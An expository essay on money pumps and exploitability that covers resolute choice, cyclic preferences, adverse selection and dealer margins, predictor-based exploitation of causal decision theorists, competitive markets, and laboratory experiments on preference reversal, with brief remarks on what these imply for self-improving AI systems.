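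Resolute choice blocks money pumps because the agent treats a series of offers as one decision. Rabinowicz argues that agents who reason competently and prefer to be better off are vulnerable to money pumps and Dutch books only if they are what he calls disunified, meaning that they decide on the parts of a package separately. The claim requires competent reasoning because even a single bet can exploit someone who doesn't recognize a logical truth.

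A person can be disunified at a single moment. Alan, for example, thought each of his two tickets on whales was fairly priced, but if he had considered them together, he would have seen that he was certain to lose 10p.

Rabinowicz finds a stranger case in Elga's two bets on rain. The agent that judges options by their lowest expected value takes both bets when they are offered in sequence, but refuses both if they are offered at the same time and it considers each in isolation. Rabinowicz thinks this sort of disunity is artificial, because the agent has to ignore a decision it is making at the same time.

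Being disunified over time is much more ordinary, since most people leave tomorrow's decisions until tomorrow. A unified agent would choose among all the final results at the start and would never choose A with $97 when it could have A with $100. Rabinowicz treats McClennen's resolute choice as a more realistic form of this unity, because a resolute agent can still depart from its plan.

In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, he says that such unity is often costly and inconvenient, and that an agent may lack the control over its future behaviour needed to achieve it. He concludes that money pumps give an agent reason to have acyclic preferences only if it is going to decide things one at a time. He suspects that rationality requires transitivity anyway, but he doesn't think a money pump can prove it.

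Comparing complete plans can take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose ten offers each have some chance of arriving. A complete plan has to cover 1,023 situations, because the answer to each offer can depend on which earlier ones came. With two possible answers in each situation, there are about 10³⁰⁸ plans. An expected-utility maximizer can find the best plan without comparing them all, by working backward through fewer than 30,000 combinations of past offers and answers and choosing separately at each one. An agent that violates independence has no guarantee that its separate choices will produce the plan it likes best. This is a good reason to want coherent preferences, even for an agent that never meets an exploiter.

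The philosopher Isaac Levi draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He accepts Dutch book arguments when the bets are all offered at once, because the agent could have refused them all. In a money pump, he says, the agent can only predict its later choices when it gets the first offer. It cannot choose at that point to refuse every offer, so it never picks an option worse than another available to it. On this view, its losses are like a tax on its preferences. Levi compares giving up the preferences to avoid the tax with the fox deciding that the grapes are sour, and he sees no general requirement to do it.

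Rabinowicz answers by changing the example so that the agent could settle the whole series at the start, but never does. Levi replied that such an agent is irrational because it ignores available options, whatever its preferences are like. Rabinowicz thinks this standard is too demanding, since nobody considers every option they have. It seems reasonable to require an agent that considers a course of action to also consider at least one that is certain to be better, if there is one. But an agent that considers only whether to accept the present offer isn't considering the plan of accepting them all, so it can overlook the plan of refusing them all without violating this requirement.

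Levi's description suits an agent that has no control over its later choices. It fits Omohundro's self-improving system less well, because a system that can change its decision procedure has some control over them. Such a system can avoid the tax, but a plan for doing so is worthwhile only if it costs less than the tax.

### Offers that no plan foresaw

A resolute agent that plans only to refuse offers needs less information than a sophisticated one. But to plan for a gain, it has to know which offers are coming, since it can't hold out for C, for example, without knowing that the trader will offer C.

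Surprises can also restart the pump, as they do for a sophisticated agent. If the trader keeps coming back unexpectedly, the agent can make a new plan each day and buy C, then B, then A. It ends up with A and $97, even though it kept every plan it made.

The agent could prevent this by including a standing clause in its first plan, such as never to finish with anything it likes less than the A and $100 it began with. It would then turn down B on the second day. This clause is close to Thornley's rule, and both need a record that outlasts each round of trading. Piper's chapter similarly argues that people need more basic capacities for memory and consistent evaluation to keep a commitment.

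No one can write a plan that covers every situation, and the philosopher Michael Bratman doesn't think agents should try to. *Rational Planning Agency* describes how partial plans settle some questions about the future and leave others open, which suits agents with limited resources. The agent then needs to know when to reconsider its plan, and Bratman argues that it should often rely on habit for this instead of deliberating each time. He also wants to avoid what critics of rule-following call rule worship, which is sticking to a rule when one can see that breaking it would be better.

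An agent could sensibly reconsider its plan only when something new happens. The agent in the Upfront Money Pump knew from the start that the trader would offer C, so it would stay with its plan. If the trader unexpectedly offered $50 for listening, the agent would think again and take the money. But this gives traders a reason to keep offers secret. An agent that makes a new plan after every surprise is no safer than the one that bought C, B and A on successive days.

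A plan can become unattractive even if the agent foresaw everything when making it. The agent that refuses every offer in the Upfront Money Pump saves $1, but it misses the free swap to C that the myopic agent makes. It would gladly have paid more than $1 for that swap.

An agent can also overestimate its resolve. Lotito describes an example from the economist Peter Hammond, in which a person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. They would rather never start than become an addict, but once addicted, they will prefer to keep taking the drug. A myopic person becomes an addict, a sophisticated person never starts, and a resolute person starts and stops in time. Someone who wrongly believes they are resolute also becomes an addict.

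How much an agent loses by abandoning its plan depends on the case. In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that means to keep A but gives in at the third offer gets C for free. In McClennen's example, an agent that gives in ends up a dollar worse off than if it had never trusted itself to keep the plan. Rabinowicz (1995) noted that an agent can combine resolute and sophisticated choice. It might use foresight to discard the plans it doubts it would keep, then resolve to follow the best of the rest.

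### Choosing a plan when preferences are cyclic

Finding the best plan is a problem in itself for an agent with cyclic preferences. In the Upfront Money Pump it can have A, B or C without paying, and whichever it plans for, it prefers one of the others. Levi thinks this is the real objection to cyclic preferences, and that money pumps add little to it.

Rabinowicz replies, as Levy does, that preferences between pairs don't determine which options are worth choosing from all three. He calls a cycle benign if the agent still regards at least one option as worth choosing when it considers them all together. The agent can then pick such an option and make the choices that lead to it. If the agent regards none as worth choosing, the cycle is vicious and the agent has no rational choice from the whole set, though it could presumably still pick at random.

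An agent with a benign cycle must, oddly, reject some result that it prefers to one it accepts. Suppose instead that it accepts anything it prefers to an acceptable result. If it considers A with $100 acceptable in the standard pump, it must also accept C with $99, then B with $98, and then A with $97, which is plainly worse than A with $100.

The agent also needs a way to decide which results to reject. Gustafsson's lenient test, which discards an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats, rules out paying for A in the Upfront Money Pump but lets the agent plan for B, which it likes less than the A it already has. If the agent also discards every plan that would leave it worse off than it is now, only A and C remain, and it prefers C. So the agent can choose sensibly in this case without ranking all the plans consistently.

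But the agent must consider the plans together and then refuse to exchange the one it chooses. Suppose a broker sells plans for 20 cents each before the trader arrives. The agent intends to keep A, but switches to the plan of holding out for C, then to B, then back to A, paying each time. It now has its original plan and is 60 cents poorer. Being resolute about individual offers doesn't help, because the broker never asks it to break a plan it still holds.

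Piper's chapter goes further and treats acting resolutely as a matter of keeping one's preferences transitive. While its plan lasts, an agent set on C does behave as if C came first in a fixed ranking. But if the same agent has no plan in force and is offered only B and C, it will take B. No utility function over A, B and C can describe both choices, since the first requires C to have the highest utility and the second requires B to have a higher utility than C.

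## Choosing whom to trade with

An agent that doesn't trust itself to keep a plan could instead avoid exploitation by refusing to trade with anyone who seems to know more than it does, or who profits from the pattern of its choices. The philosopher David Lewis wrote, in a passage on Dutch books that Levy quotes, that there aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" around, and that "if ever you see one coming, you can refuse to do business with him".

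Lewis thought this missed the point. In his view, a person who is open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational even if it carries no risk. Alan, for example, would pay a total of £1.10 for his two whale tickets if he bought them one at a time, but he would value the pair at £1 if he noticed that exactly one of them pays out. Refusing to deal with the gambler would save Alan 10p but would not remove the contradiction.

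Omohundro's prediction is about losses, though, so the remark that Lewis set aside matters more here. Levy separates its claim that exploiters are rare from its claim that an agent can easily deal with the ones it meets. Exploiters might be rare now but become common later, because an agent that reliably loses money gives others a reason to seek it out. And an agent can refuse an exploiter only if it recognizes the exploiter before trading.

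### Dangers that a utility function doesn't remove

A trader running a money pump needs to know the agent's preferences and how it chooses, but needs no special knowledge of the goods. A trader who knows more about the goods than the agent does, such as the one with the loaded coin, can exploit the agent while knowing almost nothing about it, even if the agent has a utility function. Bales adds that teaching an agent how the stock market works might be a better use of effort than tidying its preferences.

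An agent that repairs its preferences still needs some way to decide whom to trade with. This strengthens the case for screening traders, since the agent will have to do some of that work anyway. But a screen that detects well-informed traders may miss a money pump.

A money-back guarantee protects a buyer from a seller who knows that a car is faulty, because the buyer can return the car once the fault appears. But a guarantee on each swap would not protect the agent in the standard money pump, because after every swap it prefers what it has just bought to what it gave up, so it never asks for a refund. It would use the guarantee only if it could return all three purchases together and get back A and $100.

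### When a willing seller is bad news

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that differences in knowledge can destroy a market even when every trade would be worthwhile. Suppose used cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good a car is. If buyers offer $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will accept. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers lose $250 on average.

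A lower offer doesn't help, because at any price p up to $2,000, the cars on sale are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and only ¾p to buyers. A buyer is therefore right to refuse to deal with better-informed sellers, but the forgone gain is large. If both sides could see the quality, each sale would create an average gain of $500 for them to share.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a more general result. It rests on four main assumptions:

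- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before anyone gets private information, the traders have already made every deal that would benefit some of them without harming others.
- The traders agree on how to interpret new information, though they may start with different opinions.
- When they agree to a trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and acceptable to everyone. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

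Under these conditions, private information can't give anyone a reason to trade. Any deal that all the traders would accept would leave each of them indifferent, and if they all dislike risk, they won't trade at all. The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's line about not joining any club that would have him as a member.

A small betting example in the paper shows how the reasoning works. Nora and Omar bet on a harvest. Nora wins $1 from Omar if the harvest is good and pays him $1 if it is bad. A crop report is numbered from 1 to 5, but Nora and Omar each learn only part of it.

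| Report | Chance of this report and a good harvest | Chance of this report and a bad harvest | What Nora learns | What Omar learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The report is in fact a 3. Nora knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest two-thirds likely. Omar knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes a bad harvest two-thirds likely. If neither thinks about the other's reasons, both are glad to bet. But they can reason further:

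1. If the report were 1, Omar would know it and refuse, because a good harvest would be 80% likely. So if Nora had learned "1 or 2" and Omar accepted, the report would have to be 2, which is bad for her. She should refuse whenever she learns "1 or 2".
2. For the same reason, Nora would refuse if the report were 5. So if Omar had learned "4 or 5" and Nora accepted, it would have to be 4, which is bad for him. He should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5".
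3. Nora has actually learned "3 or 4". She now knows that Omar will accept only if the report is 3, and then the harvest is equally likely to be good or bad. The bet is worth nothing to her, and if she dislikes risk even slightly, she refuses. Omar reaches the same conclusion.

This argument doesn't rule out most real trade, because people have reasons to trade besides private information. *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade* mentions hedging a risk, needing cash, and misunderstanding the market. It also describes rational speculators who have none of these motives but still trade with each other, because they learn by experimenting. An agent that wants to avoid informed traders should therefore ask why the other side wants the deal, and be wary if it can't find a reason.

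That question won't expose a money pump. The trader who offers C for A and a dollar obviously wants the dollar, so the offer isn't evidence that anything is wrong with C. The theorem doesn't protect the agent either. It assumes that all traders have utility functions and start with nothing left to gain from trade, but an agent with cyclic preferences always wants another swap.

### Charging a margin instead of refusing

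Dealers in financial markets trade every day with people who may know more than they do. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) explains how a dealer can stay in business without identifying these people. The dealer in the model quotes one price for selling and a lower one for buying. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time and either trade one unit or leave. Competition holds the dealer's average profit at zero.

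Say an item is worth either $0 or $100, with equal chance, and a fifth of the customers know which. The informed customers buy if it is worth $100 and sell if it is worthless. The rest have private reasons for trading, and half of them buy while half sell. If the item is worth $100, 60% of customers will buy: the informed 20% and half of the other 80%. If it is worthless, only 40% will buy. When a customer asks to buy, the dealer should therefore reason that

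P($100 | customer buys) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%.

The break-even selling price is $60, and by the same calculation the break-even buying price is $40. Out of 100 customers, an average of ten are informed buyers and 40 are uninformed buyers. At $60, the dealer loses $40 on each informed buyer and makes $10 on each uninformed buyer, so the $400 loss and the $400 gain cancel out.

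*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity (2022)* quotes an older account of the same trade-off, in which a wider gap between the two prices reduces the dealer's losses to informed customers and increases the dealer's gains from everyone else. The dealer also learns from each trade. After selling one item at $60, the dealer thinks there is a 60% chance the item is worth $100, and raises the selling price to about $69 and the buying price to $50. If informed customers keep buying, the price moves toward $100 and they have less to gain.

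The margin drives some uninformed customers away. Suppose that 60 of the 80 uninformed customers would each gain $30 from trading at the item's average value of $50, and the other 20 would each gain only $5. Those 20 leave because they won't pay a $10 margin. Informed customers then make up a quarter of those who trade, so the dealer has to widen the margin to $12.50 to break even. The 60 still trade at that price. The dealer loses a quarter of the trades with uninformed customers, but this forgoes only $100 of the $1,900 those customers could have gained, while refusing to deal with anyone would forgo all of it.

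An agent without competitors could do much better than break even. If it set a margin just under $30, it would make almost $1,800 from the 60 honest customers and lose about $400 to the 20 informed ones.

Sometimes no margin is wide enough. If there were more than 90 informed customers for those 60 honest ones, the dealer would need a margin of more than $30, and every honest customer would leave. Glosten and Milgrom show that a market can shut down this way. It then stays shut until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way, because no trades are taking place to reveal it.

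A margin is less useful against a money pump than it is for a dealer, whose profits from honest customers cover the losses to informed ones. An agent with cyclic preferences can seem to gain on every swap, even after adding a margin, and still end up with its original good and less money. Like any minimum gain, the margin stops the pump only if it is larger than the strength of the agent's preferences between the goods.

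### Traders who can predict the agent

A trader may also know more about the agent's next choice than the agent does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. She is right 75% of the time. Either box is therefore 75% likely to be empty if the buyer takes it, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average.

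Some expected-utility maximizers will buy a box anyway. An agent who follows causal decision theory judges each option only by what it would cause, and buying a box can't change yesterday's prediction. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 100%, and at least one box must have a 50% or higher chance of holding $3. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys it. An agent who follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction and buys neither box.

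The seller can turn this average loss into a certain one. On Monday she offers not to bring the boxes on Tuesday if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday they will buy a box and probably find it empty, so they pay. They could have kept their money by refusing both offers. This resembles the Upfront Money Pump, except that the buyer's preferences are orderly. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller needn't know more than the buyer about what is in the boxes, because somebody else could make the prediction and fill them.

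The scheme works with any prediction accuracy above 50%. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller makes 5.5 cents on average. People are at least that predictable in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Bales also mentions that access to source code might make AI systems easier to exploit than people.

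The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the coin, the chosen box has a 50% chance of holding $3, and the buyer makes 50 cents on average. But if the seller can see that the buyer is using a coin, she can empty both boxes. A buyer who follows causal decision theory will then avoid the coin and go back to choosing a box predictably.

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* defends a different form of causal decision theory, under which an option must still look best at the moment of choosing it. Neither box passes that test, since deciding to take one makes the other look better, and refusing both doesn't pass either. Schwarz thinks the buyer should stay undecided, which earns money on average if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end. If she can, the problem has no stable answer, but he doesn't find it appealing to say that buying a box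 is right.

He finds a case from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the circle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with, left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a debt of $100 in the one before.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If the predictor expected it to keep A, then A holds nothing and B holds $100. If she expected it to switch to B, then A holds a debt of $100 and B holds nothing. B is better by $100 either way, so causal decision theory recommends paying the $60 to switch. If the predictor is always right, the agent ends up with an empty box and $60 less, while an agent that never switches breaks even. Schwarz compares this to other problems in which the set-up favours one type of agent over another,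 and doesn't think it refutes causal decision theory. Even so, an agent can lose money through a circle of exchanges without having cyclic preferences.

An agent can fully protect itself from the seller with two boxes by refusing both offers, which costs nothing. But if it refused every offer from anyone who could predict it, it would miss some very good deals. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box that contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take the closed box alone. An agent that refused to take part would give up at least $1,000. A better test is whether the trader profits from predicting the agent. The seller makes 25 cents on each box she sells, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem only gives money away.

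An agent that follows causal decision theory would have to apply this test even though its own calculation values one of the boxes at $1.50 or more. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent changes its mind as soon as it has paid, because its choice is then evidence that the box is probably empty. It could avoid the loss by asking, before it buys, what an outsider would expect it to get. An agent with a set of probabilities could also refuse to buy if it judged each box by its lowest expected value, because for each box, at least one probability in the set implies that the box is probably empty.

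Planning both days together only partly solves the problem. An agent that chose its whole plan on Monday wouldn't pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing on either day is certain to be better. But if the seller first turned up on Tuesday with the boxes, the agent would have had no earlier chance to plan, and it would buy one.

### What competition between traders can do

An agent might avoid exploitation by having many traders to choose from. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life. They would pay $10 million for one, but in a competitive market they pay the same price as everybody else. If they believe only one farm's apples will save them, the farmer can charge them far more.

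*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) proves a version of this for people whose preferences change over time. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply reduces what they started with. This holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, even if they are wrong. The theorem assumes that their preferences are time-separable, which roughly means that how much they enjoy consumption on one day doesn't depend on how much they consume on another.

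Laibson's slides show how the protection works. A consumer has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Today, the consumer gives the next two days equal weight, each half as much as today, and so values the plan at

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts for the three days. But tomorrow they will value the rest of the plan at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, giving the last day only half the weight of the day before. They don't foresee this change.

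| | With one trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader first offers to even out the last two days and keeps a little food as profit. The next day, the consumer again wants to eat earlier, and the trader keeps some food again. The consumer ends up with less food on each day, about a third of a unit less in all. Competing traders have to give up these profits to win the customer, so after the same two changes of mind the consumer is back at the starting point and has lost no food. Even with only one trader, a consumer who foresaw the change could have avoided the loss.

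Competition doesn't guarantee a good result. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer begins with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, foresees everything, and still trades to 3, 2 and 1. They prefer the original plan to the final one on every day, but they can't stop themselves from trading some of the last day's food tomorrow for more to eat at once. Given that, eating more today is the best they can do. Nobody has exploited them, since they still have 6 units in total.

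The theorem also has limits. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that Dutch books become plausible when trading has a cost and people misjudge their own future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, replace the assumption about separable preferences with two other conditions. A consumer is safe in a market if planning naively and planning with foresight lead to the same purchases, and some unchanging utility function fits those purchases, because the consumer then buys as if their tastes never changed.

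None of these results covers an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. Competition would still help it a little, because traders would undercut each other's fees. If a swap costs a trader one cent to arrange, the fee should fall from $1 to about a cent, and the agent would lose 3 cents a round instead of $3. But it would keep swapping until its $100 ran out, after about 10,000 trades instead of 100.

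*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about a different kind of mistake. In the paper, buyers look at one person who already has a lottery ticket and buy one if that person did well. For example, if an $80 ticket has a 50% chance of paying $100, half of the buyers will happen to look at a winner. They will buy a ticket worth $50 and lose $30 on average. The paper shows that traders can exploit such buyers through an ordinary market by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value.

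The two papers can both be right because they study different mistakes. Laibson and Yariv's consumers mispredict what they will want later, but market prices keep anyone from charging them extra for it. In Rubinstein and Spiegler's market, buyers misjudge what an asset is worth, and sellers offer them a worthless one. Competition is therefore a better defence for an agent that changes its mind than for one that misjudges what it is buying.

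Prices that a buyer overlooks cause similar trouble. Laibson describes a $29.99 printer that would use $2,400 of ink over four years, and cites a survey in which only 3% of buyers knew the price of ink when they chose their printer. Competition may not expose such charges. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, half of the customers carelessly run up $90 in fees, and the rest go to $20 worth of trouble to avoid them. A bank that breaks even will charge $55 for the account. Careless customers then pay $145, while careful ones pay the equivalent of $75, counting their trouble. A rival with no hidden fees would have to charge $100. If it taught careless customers about the fees, they would avoid them and stay with their current bank.

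Adding sellers also lowers markups slowly when customers misjudge how much they will like a product. Laibson reports that if their errors follow a bell curve, markups with a thousand sellers are about half as large as with ten. With a million sellers, they are still about a third as large as with ten.

### Recognizing an exploiter

An agent that screens its traders will make mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 traders are exploiters, and the agent's test catches 90% of them but also rejects 10% of honest traders. The agent will refuse 45 exploiters and 95 honest traders, so about two-thirds of the traders it refuses are honest. If each honest trade is worth $1 to the agent, its results are as follows.

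| | Accept everyone | Use the test | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exploiter takes $3 | Gains $800 | Gains $840 | Zero |
| Each exploiter takes $99 | Loses $4,000 | Gains $360 | Zero |

When exploiters take $3, the test is barely worth using. If it rejected 15% of honest traders instead of 10%, the agent would do better to accept everyone. When exploiters take $99, the test is very valuable because it cuts the agent's total loss to them from $4,950 to $495, though each of the five who get through can still take $99.

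A more basic difficulty is deciding what the test should look for. Every seller profits from the buyer's preferences, and the opening offer of a money pump is the same as an honest offer of C for A and a dollar. The agent can detect the pump only by comparing what it holds now with what it held before. But an agent that keeps a record of its past holdings can apply Thornley's rule or refuse to buy things back, so it doesn't need to know which sellers are honest.

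Blocking a trader after a bad experience also has limits, because the trader can come back under a new name. An exploiter who takes $3 under each name needs only 33 names to take $99. The block works if a new name costs the exploiter more than $3. The agent could arrange this by asking newcomers for a $5 deposit and returning it after a period of honest dealing, but some honest traders won't bother to pay it.

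Several traders can also run a pump together, perhaps without meaning to. Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026) describes an investor, Mr. X, who expects recent price movements to continue. Two traders, Ping and Pong, gradually take all his wealth through trades he is happy to make. The note suggests that both could honestly deny knowingly doing anything wrong, so Mr. X could question either of them and find no exploiter to avoid. Similarly, even a perfect judge of character would not turn away three honest strangers who each sell the agent one swap in its cycle.

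A rule about whom to trade with can't prevent losses that involve no trader. Omohundro's driver, for example, wastes fuel circling San Francisco Bay without anyone's encouragement. Bales acknowledges that events can lead an agent into losses like this, but thinks they justify protection only against the sequences of choices likely to arise naturally. But an adversary could look for any weakness. Screening therefore helps with the losses an adversary could cause, which are potentially the most varied, but not with waste like the driver's.

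The agent may also have no one else to trade with. Bales points out that if an AI system has exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. That limits the number of exploiters, but it also means that nobody will undercut their prices. If the mineral is worth $50 more to the agent than its price, and the only supplier can pump the agent for $9 during the deal, the agent would lose $50 by walking away and save only $9. It should trade with the supplier even though it knows it is being pumped, and look for another way to keep the $9.

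## What people, institutions and AI systems do when they are exploited

An agent that finds it is losing money to a pump could overhaul its preferences, fix only the weakness that cost it money, or carry on as before. Omohundro predicts an overhaul. Economists have tested how people respond by running real money pumps in the laboratory that exploit a common inconsistency called preference reversal.

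### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The experiments typically use pairs of bets like these.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people would rather play a safe bet than a long shot but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews three decades of research on this pattern, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1971. When they used real payoffs, 32% of the answers fitted the pattern and 5% showed the opposite inconsistency.

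Suppose someone picks a safe bet over a long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. If they mean these prices, they prefer the long shot to $4, $4 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3, leaving them with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

But most people who reverse don't seem to have cyclic preferences. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of money that fell between their two prices. Of the 620 reversals they could check this way, only 10% were true cycles. In 84% of the reversals, the person took the money over the long shot, even though they had priced the long shot above that sum. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people asked for a price in dollars start from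 the dollar prize and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds.

True cycles do occur. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked people to choose without naming prices, and collected 1,856 sets of three choices. About 14% of the sets formed a cycle in the direction that matches the usual preference reversal, and 3% in the other direction.

### What people change after losing money

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records one student's reaction to a money pump. He had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but had last priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. Lichtenstein talked him through three trades in which he bought the long shot for 550, exchanged it for the safe bet, and sold the safe bet back for 401. Halfway through, he remarked that he was losing money, and by the end he had lost 149 points.

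He agreed that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change something. The obvious one to change was his price of 550 for the long shot, which was worth only about 385 points on average. But when Lichtenstein told him he would have to go down to 399, he said that wasn't what the bet was worth to him. He also couldn't honestly say he would be happier playing the long shot. He ended the interview without changing any of his answers. The pump was only a demonstration, though, and he might have tried harder to make them consistent if his own money had been at stake.

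Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran an experiment with real money in 1985. Participants started with $7, made six choices between pairs of bets and set twelve prices, then repeated the procedure. The experimenters told one group that they could make any trade consistent with its answers, but didn't mention a pump. After each run, they pumped each member of this group once for every pair on which that person had reversed.

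| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average gap between the two prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Multiplying the number of reversals by their size gives roughly what one round of pumping could take from each person. This amount fell from about $8 to under $3 in the pumped group and from about $9 to under $6 in the other group, which nobody had exploited, so some of the improvement came from practice. The pumped group also started with more reversals than the other group and ended with nearly the same number, so part of its larger drop in number may be due to chance.

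Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) pumped people more persistently. They showed 83 participants three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. Anyone whose prices contradicted their choice lost real money and had to answer again until they were consistent. The 29 people who were inconsistent on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds. Braga's account of the results lets us compare people who had already lost money to the pump with those who hadn't.

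| | Reversed, among people already pumped | Reversed, among people never pumped |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Nobody yet pumped | 29 of 83 |
| Second pair | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third pair | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

By the third pair of bets, people who had been money-pumped almost never reversed their preferences, even though they had earlier proved prone to doing so. People who had not yet been pumped still reversed 14% of the time. After one or two losses, people learned to avoid reversals, even on new bets.

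It is less clear what the participants learned. Nobody in this experiment played the bets, so participants' opinions of them didn't affect the outcome. Braga notes that the money pump was the only part of the original design left. Participants could avoid it by naming the same price for both bets, without considering which was better.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether people who stop reversing their preferences when exploited also stop in choices that nobody is exploiting. People did, even when those choices were hypothetical and concerned the environment, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. They stopped because they lowered the prices they put on the riskier lotteries, while still preferring the same lotteries as before.

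This is a broad correction, but it isn't clearly a change of preferences. A price is supposed to be the sum of money that someone considers exactly as good as the bet. If most people who reverse would take $4 over the long shot when asked directly, as the 1990 results suggest, then a person who cuts their price from $5 to $3 has corrected a pricing error. Someone with truly cyclic preferences has no such error to correct and would have to give up a real preference. The arbitrage experiments collected only choices and prices, so they can't show what people with cyclic preferences did.

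The correction may also come more from a rule of thumb than from people reconsidering their values. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren reported in 2007 that just explaining the pump with made-up examples had similar effects. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) says Cherry and Shogren also found that people afterward put lower prices on unlikely prizes in general, including ones that weren't part of any pair. A rule like "don't pay much for long shots" would produce this result, and it is good advice for people who overprice them.

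### Ordinary markets teach less

Outside the laboratory, few traders openly run money pumps on their customers. Loomes and colleagues say this usually happens only in confidence tricks. They also say that people probably protect themselves less by making their preferences consistent than by simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. If so, most people's defence against money pumps is already a rule about which offers to consider.

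They also explain why many errors might persist in a market. On the most plausible account of market discipline, people correct only the mistakes that have cost them money. Suppose someone values a mug at $5 but bids $8 in an auction where every winner pays the same market price. If that price is $6, they overpay by $1 and have reason to bid less next time. If it is $4, they pay less than the mug is worth to them, and if it is $9, they don't buy it. Bidding too much loses them nothing in either of those cases, so they don't correct the error.

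When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without a pump, the usual gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept for it shrank, but preference reversals did not decrease. A 1996 study by James Cox and David Grether had more encouraging results. In its real-money auctions, the share of people who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher fell from 75% to 28% by the fifth auction, though the opposite inconsistency rose from 8% to 33%.

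Part of that change could be imitation. In these auctions, five people offered to sell a bet, and the lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price. Sellers who moved their next asking price toward the last market price would usually lower it, and prices for long shots had further to fall. In Cox and Grether's data, people did follow earlier prices. A seller who copies the market can look more consistent without having worked out what the bet is worth to them.

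People in ordinary experiments may also lose too little money from their errors to notice. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that reversals cost his participants about 0.6 cents per decision, or roughly 12 cents if the decision was the one that counted. Braga replies that this estimate is close to a minimum, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to the person pricing it. In one of his examples, the true cost is four times the visible cost. Even so, the losses are small, and the money pump index suggests the same for grocery shoppers.

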